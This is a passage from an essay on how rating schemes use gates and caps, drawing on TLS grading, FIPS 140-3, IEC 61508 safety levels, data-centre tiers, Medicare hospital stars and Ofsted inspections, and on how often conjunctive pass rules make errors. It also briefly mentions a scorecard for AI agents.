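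A cap can only persuade people who look at the grade. Tiefenau and von Zezschwitz (2018), in *The Struggle is Real*, collected results from the SSL Labs front page for 77 days. Some kind of A went to 64% of domains tested twice and nearly 75% of those tested six times. This fits with administrators adjusting their servers until they like the grade, though those who test six times are probably keener to begin with. About 92% of first sessions included only one test, and more than 21% of domains finished with a C or worse. The tested sites made up about 0.12% of the roughly 115 million that used TLS.

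Most sites with good configurations get them from a service provider. Simoiu and colleagues scanned 678,000 popular sites in September 2019 and gave nearly 90% of them an A or a B. A single configuration from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, accounted for 52% of all the As. People who set up servers by hand did much worse, often after following bad advice. Of the online guides the researchers examined, 89% recommended the outdated TLS 1.0. If a grade cap led one large provider to change its default settings, it could improve more sites than years of urging individual administrators to change theirs.

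### FIPS 140-3: the lowest section sets the level

FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the chips, devices and software libraries that store keys and encrypt data. Federal agencies that protect sensitive information with cryptography must use modules that have passed its tests. An accredited laboratory examines each module in eleven areas, including its interfaces, user identification, physical casing, key management, self-tests and the vendor's development process.

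In most areas the module earns a level from 1 to 4. For physical security, level 1 requires only ordinary production-quality parts. Level 2 adds a casing that shows when someone has tampered with it, and level 3 adds a response, such as erasing the keys when someone opens the cover. Level 4 requires the module to detect break-in attempts from any direction. The module's overall level is the lowest it earns in any area, and it must also meet every requirement in the areas that have no levels.

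Suppose a cryptographic module reaches level 3 in eight areas but only level 1 for identifying its users. The average of the nine is 2.8, which a buyer might reasonably round up to 3. But level 1 doesn't require a module to check who is using it, so a thief could use it to decrypt data without breaking through its strong casing. The module's overall level is therefore 1. Using the minimum makes sense here because each area blocks a different route to the keys.

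Using the lowest level as the overall level can also hide a strength that somebody needs. The YubiKey 5 FIPS, a small device for logging in to computers, passed under the previous version of the standard at level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security. People carry these devices and lose them, so the casing matters a lot. US government login guidelines from 2017 therefore required, for the most secure logins, both level 2 overall and level 3 for physical security, which was possible because the certificates list the level for each area. An area that doesn't apply, such as the casing of a pure software library, doesn't lower the overall level, but the standard limits software modules to level 2 anyway.

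Practitioners complain mostly about how long certification takes. A certificate covers an exact version of a module, so when a vendor fixes a bug, the new version is uncertified until it completes the process, which can take more than a year. Security fixes have a shorter route, but until it is complete, the gate may undermine the security it is supposed to guarantee by making an agency choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate.

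A module can also reach a high level in every area and still have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a weakness in how certain Infineon chips generated RSA keys. It let attackers work out some private keys from the public ones. Products with FIPS 140-2 certificates had contained the flawed code for years. In 2019 Yubico had to replace some FIPS models of its security keys because the random numbers they produced just after being switched on were partly predictable. The predictable data was left over from self-tests that the standard required.

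### IEC 61508: limits on the level a design can claim

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and level 4 is the most demanding. For a system that has to act less than once a year, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed.

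| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Under the standard, a designer can't claim a level from the calculated probability alone. The hardware's design and its development process also limit the level that can be claimed, and the lowest limit applies.

The hardware limit depends on two quantities. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the system is sure to survive. It is 0 for a single sensor and 1 for a pair in which either can trigger the shutdown. The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either harmless or noticed in time:

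SFF = (λS + λDD)/(λS + λDD + λDU)

Here λS is the rate of safe failures, which shut the plant down for no reason, λDD is the rate of dangerous failures that the sensor's self-tests detect, and λDU is the rate of dangerous failures that they miss. For complex parts such as anything with a microprocessor, whose ways of failing nobody can list completely, these are the highest levels a designer can claim:

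| Safe failure fraction | Survives 0 faults | Survives 1 fault | Survives 2 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | none | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

#### A pressure sensor with numbers

Imagine a pressure sensor with a microprocessor. Per hour, its failure rates are λS = 2 × 10⁻⁷, λDD = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and λDU = 1 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers test it fully once a year, or every 8,760 hours. An undetected fault lasts half a year on average before the next test finds it, so the probability that the sensor fails when needed is roughly:

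λDU × T/2 = 10⁻⁷ × 8,760/2 = 0.00044

That is good enough for SIL 3. But the safe failure fraction is (2 + 2)/(2 + 2 + 1) = 80%, and a single sensor has no fault tolerance, so the designer can claim only SIL 1.

The designer can raise the limit by adding a second sensor or by improving the self-tests so that λDU falls to 0.4 × 10⁻⁷ and λDD rises to 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The next table assumes that one in ten dangerous failures disables both sensors in a pair.

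| Design | Probability of failure on demand | Level from the probability | Level the hardware allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| one sensor | 0.00044 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 |
| two sensors | 0.000044 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 |
| one sensor, better self-tests | 0.00018 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| two sensors, better self-tests | 0.000018 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

The hardware gate limits the grade in all four designs. It exists partly because failure rates are often guesses. Manufacturers may estimate them from clean laboratories or incomplete returns, while the sensor operates on a hot, vibrating pipe. If the true λDU of the single sensor were more than about 2.3 times the estimate, the probability of failure would be too high for SIL 3. A SIL 1 claim would still hold if the true rate were 200 times the estimate.

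The calculation also leaves out design mistakes such as software bugs, because failure rates only describe parts that wear out or break at random. The standard therefore gives each component a systematic capability from 1 to 4, based on how carefully its developers specified, built and tested it. A sensor with a systematic capability of 2 can reach at most SIL 2 on its own, however rarely its parts break. Adding an identical sensor doesn't raise that limit, because both have the same bugs. Two sufficiently independent designs, each with a capability of 2, can together count as 3. So if both sensors in the last row of the table are the same model with a capability of 2, the limit drops from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

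#### Getting a better grade from a worse sensor

Engineers object mainly to the safe failure fraction. Suppose the manufacturer of the original sensor adds parts that often fail safely, and λS rises from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷. The safe failure fraction becomes (7 + 2)/(7 + 2 + 1) = 90%, and a single sensor now qualifies for SIL 2. Its dangerous failures are as common as before, but it causes more than three times as many needless shutdowns, and restarting a plant has dangers of its own. Adding easy checks to a scorecard inflates a grade in the same way, but here the added parts get the sensor past a gate, because the gated property is itself a ratio.

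The 2010 edition of the standard closed part of this loophole by excluding failures that have no effect on the safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009) had already gone further and considered the safe failure fraction an unnecessary concept, though they accepted that some limit on the hardware might be needed to compensate for design mistakes.

The standard now has a second route that doesn't use the safe failure fraction. If a designer has good failure data from real use, the limit depends only on fault tolerance, and a SIL 3 system must survive at least one fault. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, dropped the safe failure fraction from its requirements in 2016. Both changes kept the gate but replaced the measurement that triggers it, which seems the right fix when people accept the reason for a gate but can game the check.

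### Uptime's data centre tiers

The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres, sorts their power and cooling into four tiers.

| Tier | What the site can withstand |
|---|---|
| I | short power cuts, with a backup generator, but maintenance means shutting down |
| II | the failure of some machines, because there are spare pumps, generators and the like |
| III | planned maintenance on any part, without interrupting the computers |
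| IV | any single unplanned failure, without interrupting the computers |

The weakest subsystem that affects operation sets the tier of the whole site. Uptime gives the example of a site with Tier IV backup power and Tier II cooling, which is rated Tier II. Uptime doesn't award fractional tiers or average the subsystems' ratings, so the site can't be rated Tier III.

Computers need power and cooling at the same time, so the site is a series system, but the gate covers more than that dependence. For example, a cooling system might send all its water through one valve that fails once in 50 years and takes 10 hours to replace. That averages 0.2 hours of downtime a year, or 99.998% availability, but the site fails the test for Tier III because nobody can service the valve without turning off the cooling. A yearly average also reflects little of what happens on the day the valve breaks, when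 every computer in the building starts to overheat.

The Uptime Institute used to publish expected downtime for each data center tier, from 28.8 hours a year for Tier I to 0.4 hours for Tier IV. It removed the figures from its standard in 2009, but sales brochures still quote them. The tier describes what a site can withstand, but how often the site goes down also depends on the people who run it.

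The most serious limit on Uptime's tiers as a guide to reliability is that they don't cover staffing or training. A technician who switches off the wrong circuit can bring down a site that would have survived a broken generator, and Uptime regularly names failure to follow procedures as a common cause in its outage reports. Uptime introduced a separate standard for operations in 2010, with its own ratings of bronze, silver and gold.

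Operators have also complained about competitors who advertise a tier they never built. Uptime certifies design documents as well as finished buildings, and some companies used a design certificate to sell a site that didn't match the design. Since 2014, design certificates have expired after two years. In 2017 the US operator Switch, unhappy with how others were using the tiers, announced its own "Tier 5" standard.

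A data center's tier covers only what is inside one site, so it can be a poor estimate of the reliability of a service that runs from several. A company that runs the same service from three cities can lose one building without its customers noticing, so it may sensibly choose three Tier II sites over one Tier IV site. The low tier still describes each building accurately, but it doesn't account for the backup that the other two cities provide.

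## A cap added to hospital ratings and one removed from school inspections

While engineers can ask what limits a Tier II data centre, patients choosing a hospital and parents choosing a school often see only the grade, and few know that a gate may have set it. In 2026 the US agency that rates hospitals added a mild gate for poor safety. England's school inspectorate had a much harsher gate for child protection, but it lost most of its effect in 2024, when the government abolished the overall grade.

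### How Medicare turns 52 measures into stars

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, and rates about 70% of the hospitals it lists from one to five stars. CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026), a briefing for hospitals, describes the method. CMS converts 52 measures to a common scale on which higher is better, sorts them into five groups and averages the scores within each group. A hospital's summary score is a weighted average of its group scores.

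| Measure group | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | deaths, for example after a heart attack or pneumonia |
| Safety of care | 22% | infections caught in hospital, complications and other avoidable harm |
| Readmission | 22% | patients who have to come back after going home |
| Patient experience | 22% | survey answers on staff, cleanliness, noise and so on |
| Timely and effective care | 12% | whether patients promptly get the care they should |

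Safety of care has eight measures: six infection rates, one measure of complications, and a composite of harms such as bedsores and falls. If a hospital has no scores in a group, CMS divides that group's weight among the others. For a hospital without safety scores, mortality, readmission and patient experience each count for 28% and timely care for 15%.

To get any stars, a hospital needs at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. CMS then compares it only with hospitals that have enough measures in the same number of groups. Of the 3,203 hospitals with stars in 2026, 2,277 have enough measures in all five groups, 749 in four and 177 in three.

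K-means clustering turns the summary scores into stars. It starts with five provisional centres and assigns each hospital to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its hospitals and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Hospitals in the top cluster get five stars and those in the bottom cluster get one. There is no fixed pass mark or share of hospitals for each star. In 2026, 12% of rated hospitals got five stars, 30% four, 31% three, 21% two and 6% one.

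Stars are therefore relative. A hospital can perform the same as last year and lose a star because its peers improved. Medicare's public page, *Overall star rating for hospitals*, says that the stars compare hospitals with each other. It doesn't say that a four-star hospital is safe, though some patients will surely read the rating that way.

### Five stars and poor safety

Under these weights, a hospital that scores one unit lower on safety can make up for it by scoring a third of a unit higher on each of mortality, readmission and patient experience. When CMS analysed its own ratings, it found that hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety usually had few stars overall, but that a handful had five, according to the *CY 2026 OPPS ASC Final Rule Summary* (2025) from HFMA, a trade body for hospital finance managers.

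In CMS's *Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2025), a fact sheet on the payment rule that contains the change, the agency calls those five-star ratings an "acute concern". Its remedy has two stages:

- In 2026, a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety can get at most four stars.
- From 2027, a hospital in the lowest quarter loses one star, whatever rating it would otherwise have had, down to a minimum of one.

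The deduction replaces the cap, so no hospital drops from five stars to three. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

CMS acted more slowly than SSL Labs, which sometimes adds a gate within days. It consulted hospitals and patients for about three years before it adopted the cap. On 2024 data, the cap would have changed the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals. When it took effect in 2026, it changed the ratings of 15 of 3,203.

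Those 15 are about 0.5% of rated hospitals, but the cap could only affect the 400 that would otherwise have had five stars. It removed nearly 4% of them from that group, leaving 385. This matters to patients who consider only five-star hospitals, but makes no difference to those who would accept four.

The cap applied to far more hospitals than it affected. In 2026, 2,359 rated hospitals had at least three safety measures. If CMS calculates the lowest quarter for safety among those hospitals, about 590 were in it, and the cap lowered the ratings of only 15. The others' average scores had already kept them at four stars or fewer.

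Some commenters wanted CMS to cap these hospitals at three or two stars instead of four. According to HFMA, CMS replied that the other measure groups matter too and that its policy strikes a good balance. About 42% of rated hospitals have four or five stars, so a hospital capped at four can still be in that top group. As suggested earlier, a cap should be set below every grade whose public meaning would be false. That is hard to do here because CMS has never defined what four stars mean, except that they are better than three.

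### Hospitals without enough safety data

The requirement for three safety measures is a sensible protection against unreliable results, since a small hospital may treat so few patients that a single infection greatly changes its rate. But the requirement also exempts most hospitals in the two smaller peer groups from the cap.

| Measure groups with enough data | Rated hospitals | With at least three safety measures | Outside the rule |
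|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 177 | 34 | 143 |
| Four | 749 | 48 | 701 |
| Five | 2,277 | 2,277 | 0 |

The cap can't apply to 844 hospitals, or 26% of those with stars, because they have too few safety measures. In the middle peer group, 86 hospitals got five stars, but only 48 hospitals of any rating had enough safety measures. At least 38 five-star hospitals were therefore exempt, more than twice as many as the cap affected.

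Nobody knows how many of the 38 hospitals would be in the lowest quarter for safety if the data existed, and they may all be very safe. But their five-star ratings now mean something different from a large hospital's, even though they look the same. CMS has checked that a large five-star hospital isn't in the lowest quarter, but it may have had no safety data to check for a small one.

Hospitals can't exempt themselves by withholding bad results. CMS says they generally can't choose which measures it collects, and that a score is left out of the rating only when it misses a threshold, such as a minimum number of cases. If a hospital has only one or two safety measures, they still count toward its average, but if it has none, safety doesn't affect its rating.

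Some commenters worried that the new rule would hurt small and rural hospitals, which have fewer resources. CMS answered that hospital type had no strong association with safety performance in its simulation. The rule also exempts most of the smallest hospitals. CMS's figures for 2026 imply that 414 critical access hospitals, a Medicare category for small and mostly remote hospitals, had stars. At least 322 of them had fewer than three safety measures, so the rule doesn't apply to them. It is therefore unlikely to lower many critical access hospitals' ratings unfairly, but patients also can't rely on it for a warning about poor safety at the exempt ones.

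### A gate that a quarter of hospitals must fail

An agent either has isolation or lacks it, and every agent on the market could have it. But hospitals can't all be in the top three quarters for safety, because one quarter of them will rank at the bottom however safe they all become.

The gate can show which hospitals are doing worse than others, but not which are dangerous. If every hospital in the country halved its infections, complications and other harms, patients would be much safer, but roughly the same hospitals would trigger the gate. If every hospital got equally worse, no more hospitals would trigger it.

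CMS admits that a hospital can improve and still get a lower rating because the cutoff is a quartile. It chose a quartile anyway because, it said, the principle of "do no harm" should push every hospital to keep improving, and a quartile puts pressure on more than a few extreme cases. CMS also retires measures on which nearly all hospitals do very well, and none of the safety measures is close to that point, so there is still a real difference between the bottom and the rest.

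That last reason is the best one, but it depends on the size of the difference, which a quartile doesn't measure. The hospital just below the line may be only slightly worse than the one just above it. Euro NCAP's thresholds can also separate nearly equal scores, but carmakers know those thresholds in advance and can aim for them, while a hospital has to guess how much its competitors will improve.

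A fixed standard would avoid this, at least for infections. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already divides each hospital's infections by the number expected from national data for a baseline period. CMS could gate hospitals that clearly exceed the expected number, whether that is 5% of hospitals or 40%. It would then have to defend the threshold and update it as care improves. Avoiding that may be part of the appeal of using a quartile.

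The four conditions for a gated property don't fit a low rank very well. Poor safety can do serious harm by itself, and friendly nursing doesn't make up for an infection, but a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety isn't necessarily unsafe. Even if all hospitals were safe and nearly alike, a quarter of them would still rank lowest.

### From a cap to a deduction

The deduction planned for 2027 would affect many more hospitals than the cap. On 2024 data, it would have lowered the ratings of 459 of 2,847 hospitals, or 16%. These include the 14 five-star hospitals whose ratings the cap would also have lowered, and 445 that would otherwise have had two, three or four stars.

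| Stars before the rule | With the 2026 cap | With the 2027 deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table applies to hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety. The best rating they can get is four stars in both years, but the deduction gives safety more influence on the ratings of those that would otherwise get fewer than five stars. CMS says it wants to apply a higher standard across a broad range of hospitals, not only the few with five stars.

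The deduction arguably counts safety twice, since poor safety already lowers the summary score through its 22% weight. Several commenters complained that the update would overvalue safety compared with other things patients care about. CMS pointed out that even a hospital in the lowest quarter for safety could still reach four stars. That shows safety doesn't override everything else, but it doesn't explain why a three-star hospital should lose another star for a weakness already included in its rating. CMS could give safety more influence by raising its weight, but that wouldn't concentrate the extra influence on the worst results, as a deduction does.

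The deduction also removes some information, because a one-star hospital can't lose a star. A two-star hospital with poor safety drops to one star, the same rating as hospitals whose overall scores were worse before the deduction.

CMS may have changed the plan since then. The introduction to its July fact sheet on the next payment rule, *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), mentions a proposal to make the star method emphasise safety. The rest of the fact sheet doesn't describe this proposal, and the sentence closely follows one from the year before, so it could be left over from that earlier text. CMS issued the final rule on 3 November, according to Muoio (2026) in the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. Unless that rule changed the method, the one-star deduction will apply to the 2027 ratings.

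### A cap that patients can't see

CMS didn't plan to mark the capped hospitals on its public website or tell them directly that they were capped. A hospital can find out by comparing the summary score in its private report with the published range for five stars. If the score is in that range but the hospital has four stars, the cap is the reason.

Patients don't get that private report. A determined person could use the data and code that CMS publishes to work out every hospital's safety quartile, but a patient who needs care urgently won't do that. CMS also leaves the peer groups off the website because patients it consulted suggested they would be confusing.

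A patient can't infer much from a local hospital's drop from five stars to four. Between 2025 and 2026, 88 hospitals lost their fifth star, and the cap explains at most 15 of those cases. The others dropped for ordinary reasons, such as a lower score or better competitors. From 2027, a three-star hospital might be average at everything, or it might have a serious infection problem but would otherwise have four stars.

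Patients can still find the individual safety results on the same website, but an overall rating exists because most people won't look for them. Some commenters warned that the new method would confuse patients, and CMS promised to consider explaining it in plain language. A line under the stars, such as "limited to four stars by safety of care", would give patients most of the explanation they need.

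### Ofsted's safeguarding judgement

Parents in England could see why a school had received the lowest grade, because Ofsted, the national schools inspectorate, published the reason with the grade. Until September 2024, Ofsted gave each state school one of four overall grades: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. It used the same scale for the quality of education, behaviour and attitudes, personal development, and leadership and management, and for early years or sixth-form teaching where a school offered it.

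Safeguarding is the work a school does to protect children from abuse, neglect and other harm, such as checking new staff and passing on concerns about a pupil. Inspectors judged it effective or ineffective rather than giving it a grade of its own. If they judged it ineffective, under the inspection handbook they would grade leadership inadequate and, in nearly all cases, the whole school too. A school could correct a minor slip, such as a missing entry in a register, before the inspection ended.

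The reason for a gate is that a school may leave a child in danger if it doesn't follow up signs of abuse, and excellent maths teaching does nothing to reduce that danger.

The gate was harsh because it sent a school straight to the lowest grade, inadequate. A 2016 law required the education secretary to order any school run by the local council that received this grade to become an academy, which in practice meant handing it to an outside trust. Heads could reasonably expect to lose their jobs.

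### Caversham Primary School

Inspectors visited Caversham Primary School in Reading, which had been rated outstanding since 2009, in November 2022. They graded the quality of education, behaviour, personal development and early years good. They graded leadership and management inadequate because safeguarding was ineffective, and the overall grade was also inadequate. The faults they found included poor records of concerns about pupils, gaps in staff training and incomplete checks on some employees.

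Ruth Perry, the head teacher, learned the provisional result at the end of the inspection. She took her own life in January 2023, and Ofsted published the report that March.

In December 2023 the senior coroner for Berkshire, Heidi Connor, concluded that the inspection had contributed to Perry's death and had in parts lacked fairness, respect and sensitivity. An inquest looks at how someone died, so this one didn't decide whether the safeguarding judgement was right. She then sent Ofsted and the government a formal report on preventing future deaths. She was concerned that inspectors had little training in dealing with a distressed head, that there was no clear policy for pausing an inspection, and that heads were afraid to talk to anyone about a confidential result.

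She also objected that the grade itself gave the same word to a school that was dreadful in every respect and to an otherwise good school with problems it might have fixed before the report came out. Caversham received that word despite four good grades out of five. Hard fails on the agent scorecard have the same fault.

The result was also slow to change, as inspectors returned only in June 2023, seven months after the first visit, and then graded the school good. Record-keeping and staff checks are among the easier things for a school to fix, but the earlier grade stayed public for months after parents first saw it. A web server that gets an F from SSL Labs can regain its A the same day. If a gate depends on something people can fix quickly, there should be a quick way to lift the limit it puts on the grade.

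Ofsted accepted some of this before the inquest. In June 2023 it said it would return within three months to schools it had graded inadequate only because of safeguarding. From September 2024, it began suspending inspections of schools whose only failing was safeguarding, for up to three months, so that they could fix the problem before getting a grade.

A milder cap could also have addressed the coroner's objection. "Requires improvement, limited by ineffective safeguarding" would have been true of Caversham, and parents would still have learned from it that something important was wrong. That grade would have been less suitable for a school that knowingly left children with an abuser, but Ofsted could have kept "inadequate" for such cases. The debate was instead about whether to have an overall grade at all.

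### From one word to a report card

The House of Commons education committee called for an alternative to single-word grades in January 2024. The Conservative government refused, arguing that the overall grade gave parents a clear summary and helped officials decide when to intervene. Labour won the election that July, and in September the new government abolished the overall grade for state schools with immediate effect. Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, said that single headline grades were "low information for parents and high stakes for schools". In a survey for Ofsted's consultation, only about four in ten parents and three in ten professionals supported such grades.

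For the next school year, schools kept their separate grades. Ineffective safeguarding still lowered the leadership grade, so a version of the gate remained at the level of the separate grades.

In November 2025 Ofsted introduced report cards that grade schools in six areas: inclusion, curriculum and teaching, achievement, attendance and behaviour, personal development and well-being, and leadership and governance. Early years and sixth forms, where a school has them, get their own grades. The five grades, from lowest to highest, are "urgent improvement", "needs attention", "expected standard", "strong standard" and "exceptional". Inspectors judge safeguarding separately, as either "met" or "not met".

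Schools no longer receive an overall grade that a safeguarding failure could limit. A report card can show parents a "strong standard" for curriculum and "not met" for safeguarding. But safeguarding can still affect what happens to the school next, because a school that doesn't meet the standards can be placed in a formal category of concern, which brings monitoring visits and may lead the government to step in.

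### One grade or separate results

| Scheme | What triggers the rule | Effect on the overall grade | Where the public can see the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS in 2026 | lowest quarter for safety | at most four stars out of five | not marked beside the stars |
| CMS from 2027 | lowest quarter for safety | one star fewer | no firm plan, but CMS may add an explanation |
| Ofsted until 2024 | ineffective safeguarding | nearly always the lowest of four grades | in the inspection report |
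| Ofsted since November 2025 | safeguarding standards not met | no overall grade | as a separate result on the report card |

A single grade with a gate lets people learn one useful thing without reading further. A school rated inadequate, for example, clearly has serious problems. But the grade doesn't show which problems the school has or how good the rest of it is. In the hospital ratings, the cap is so mild that readers can easily miss the problem altogether, because four stars still looks like a good rating.

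Report cards keep each result visible, but parents choosing a school still have to combine the results themselves. Dawes's studies suggest that people know what to look for but are poor at combining it. Some parents may decide that strong teaching makes up for a "not met" in safeguarding, which is the trade-off the old gate existed to prevent. Others will make their own league tables, as newspapers do. Showing safeguarding as "met" or "not met" helps, because it is much harder to overlook than another result on a five-grade scale.

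Readers are probably best served by seeing the overall grade, the reason for any limit and the separate results together. CMS has all three but doesn't show the reason. Ofsted provided all three before 2024, but the public mostly remembered the one-word overall grade, which is easier to use in an estate agent's advertisement than a paragraph from an inspection report.

The consequences of a grade matter more to the people being graded than its form. When a hospital loses a star, thousands of staff share some embarrassment, but a primary school has one head, whom parents know by name, and an inadequate grade could end that person's career. Ofsted could have kept the overall grade and made its consequences much less severe by giving schools time to fix the problem, or by separating the grade from the order to change who runs the school.

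It is also doubtful that report cards have solved the problem. Before introducing them, Ofsted commissioned an independent assessment of their effect on well-being from Sinéad McBrearty, who runs the charity Education Support. She concluded that the new framework did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result. Julia Waters, Ruth Perry's sister, argued that it kept many of the old system's dangers. Heads now have at least six grades to worry about, and a "not met" for safeguarding can still lead to government intervention.

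## Errors, missing evidence and the number of gates

If a "not met" for safeguarding can lead the government to intervene in a school, the inspectors' accuracy matters a lot. Every check goes wrong sometimes, and a gate makes each mistake more serious. Suppose an assessor wrongly fails a perfect agent on isolation. Under the invented scorecard's weighted total, the agent loses 15 points and gets a B instead of an A, but with the isolation gate it gets a D.

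Each extra gate is also another opportunity for a mistake. If each of k gates wrongly fails a sound system with probability a, and the mistakes are independent, the system gets past all of them with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one wrongful cap is therefore:

1 − (1 − a)^k

If each gate wrongly fails 5% of sound systems and the errors are independent, a sound system has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three gates, a 40% chance with ten and a 64% chance with twenty. To keep the overall risk at 5% with ten gates, each gate could wrongly fail only about 0.5% of sound systems. If the errors aren't independent, the risk with ten gates at 5% each could be anywhere from 5%, when the same sound systems fail every gate, to 50%, when no sound system fails more than one.

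A weighted total is less sensitive to errors in single checks than gates are. Suppose all ten checks on the invented scorecard have this 5% error rate. Without gates, a perfect agent gets a D or worse only if it loses more than 30 points, which takes at least three wrong results and happens at most 1.2% of the time. With gates on isolation, approval and protected secrets, it gets a D or worse at least 14% of the time.

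When checks return scores instead of passes and fails, errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average. If n scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of σ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only σ/√n. If a system's true score is 80 in each of nine areas and σ is 6 points, its average will usually be within 2 points of 80. But its lowest score will average about 71 if the errors follow a bell curve, because the lowest score is the one with the most negative error. Rules that take the minimum therefore tend to underrate systems that are equally good at everything.

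Averaging only reduces random error, though. It can't correct the example agent's B, which doesn't come from a mistake in any check.

### Requiring a second failure

Designers can reduce wrongful caps by requiring a system to fail the same gate in two independent tests, but this also makes real defects easier to miss. The table uses assumed rates for a single test, which wrongly fails 5% of sound systems and catches 80% of real defects.

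| What triggers the gate | Sound systems wrongly capped, one gate | Sound systems wrongly capped, ten gates | Real defects caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| failing a single test | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| failing both of two tests | 0.25% | 2.5% | 64% |
| failing either of two tests | 9.75% | 64% | 96% |
| failing at least two of three tests | 0.7% | 7% | 90% |

Requiring two failures almost eliminates wrongful caps, but it lets more than a third of the systems that lack the property keep their high grade. The two-out-of-three rule makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single test because it uses more evidence. The assessor needs a third test only when the first two disagree, which happens 9.5% of the time for a sound system.

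These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent. Even a correlation of 0.25 between them raises the chance that both tests wrongly fail a sound system from 0.25% to 1.4%, and the chance that the system wrongly fails at least one of ten gates from 2.5% to 13%. Rerunning the same script on the same machine will probably repeat the earlier error. Retesting also can't catch a fault that the test doesn't check for, such as the faulty actions that Zabolotnii's detectors all missed.

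### Pass rules in examinations

Universities have to decide whether students must pass every exam or may make up for a bad result with a good one. Douglas's *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions* (2007) describes a way to estimate how often such rules lead to wrong decisions. The method fits a statistical model to real scores, simulates the scores people might have got on another day, and compares the resulting decisions with the ones their true abilities would earn. In the simulations, adding up the scores worked well under almost all conditions, while giving people more attempts had mixed results.

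Douglas and Mislevy published the method in 2010. According to Yocarini's *Testing in Higher Education* (2019), they found that requiring a pass on every test led to more wrongful fails and more wrongful passes than averaging the scores did. The difference grew with the number of tests.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, applied the method to 147 medical students in Heidelberg. The students had to pass two written exams and a practical one, and could retake each of them twice. All three were fairly good exams, with reliabilities above 0.75 on a scale where 1 means no random error. Here are the model's estimates, scaled up to 1,000 students:

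| | One attempt at each exam | Up to three attempts at each exam |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified students who fail | 19 | 11 |
| Unqualified students who pass | 4 | 12 |
| Qualified students who fail | 34 | 2 |

With one attempt, the three exams catch most of the unqualified students, but nearly two thirds of those who fail are qualified. Only 23 students in 1,000 are unqualified, so even a small error rate among the other 977 produces more wrongful fails than there are unqualified students. A gate on a property that nearly every system has would have the same problem.

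Retakes almost eliminate wrongful fails, but they let more than half of the unqualified students through. Letting a system retry after a failed test changes the gate in the same way, because the system must then fail several times before it is marked as failing. Möltner and colleagues assume that students learn nothing between attempts, but some of the 12 would presumably have studied and deserved their pass, just as a developer may fix a sandbox before the next test.

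#### Averages with a minimum

Yocarini simulated many versions of a Dutch first-year course with 8 or 12 exams, using data from 821 psychology students. Dutch grades run from 1 to 10. These are the average results for four rules that all require an average of at least 5.5:

| Minimum grade on every exam | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
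| none | 2% | 62% | 6% |
| 4 | 14% | 41% | 17% |
| 5 | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| 5.5 | 31% | 21% | 24% |

Few students have a true average below 5.5, so the plain average makes the fewest mistakes overall, even though it passes 62% of unqualified students. The order reverses when the standard rises to 6.5. Averaging then gets 23% of decisions wrong, while requiring 6.5 on every exam gets only 10% wrong, because hardly anyone really reaches that level in every subject and the rule rightly fails most students.

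As the formula for gates predicts, going from 8 exams to 12 raises the share of qualified students who fail from 28% to 35% under the rule that requires 5.5 on every exam. Under the plain average, that share falls from about 2% to 1%. The strict rule fails far fewer qualified students when the exams are more reliable, with 43% failing at a reliability of 0.4 and 20% at 0.8.

However, these figures can't show which rule is best, because "qualified" means something different in each row. Yocarini applies each rule to the students' true abilities and counts how often their exam results lead to a different decision. Under the plain average, a student who knows no statistics but is good at everything else counts as qualified, so passing that student isn't a mistake. By the same standard, giving the example agent a B would be correct. The designer still has to decide what "qualified" should mean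 before using the simulations to check how reliably a rule identifies it.

*A comparison of compensatory and conjunctive testing in higher education* (in Dutch, *Een vergelijking van compensatoir en conjunctief toetsen in het hoger onderwijs*, 2015) raises the related objection that averages are unreliable too, and mainly change which kind of mistake is more common. Supporters of averaging usually defend it by pointing to the unreliability of single exams.

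A compromise is to require a certain average and a lower minimum for each part. The GED tests, a US alternative to a high-school diploma, worked this way from 2002 to 2013. Candidates needed an average of at least 450 over five tests and at least 410 on each, on a scale from 200 to 800, according to GED Testing Service's *Score Scale and Content Descriptions for the GED® tests*.

The 40-point gap makes candidates less likely to fail through bad luck. Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 20 points and a candidate's true score is 450 on all five tests. The candidate would miss a minimum of 410 on at least one test about 11% of the time, compared with 97% for a minimum of 450.

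A gate can leave a similar margin if the property comes in degrees. The margin lets through some systems that actually fall slightly short. That is reasonable for the completeness of logs, for example, but harder to justify for isolation, where a single escaped script can do the damage.

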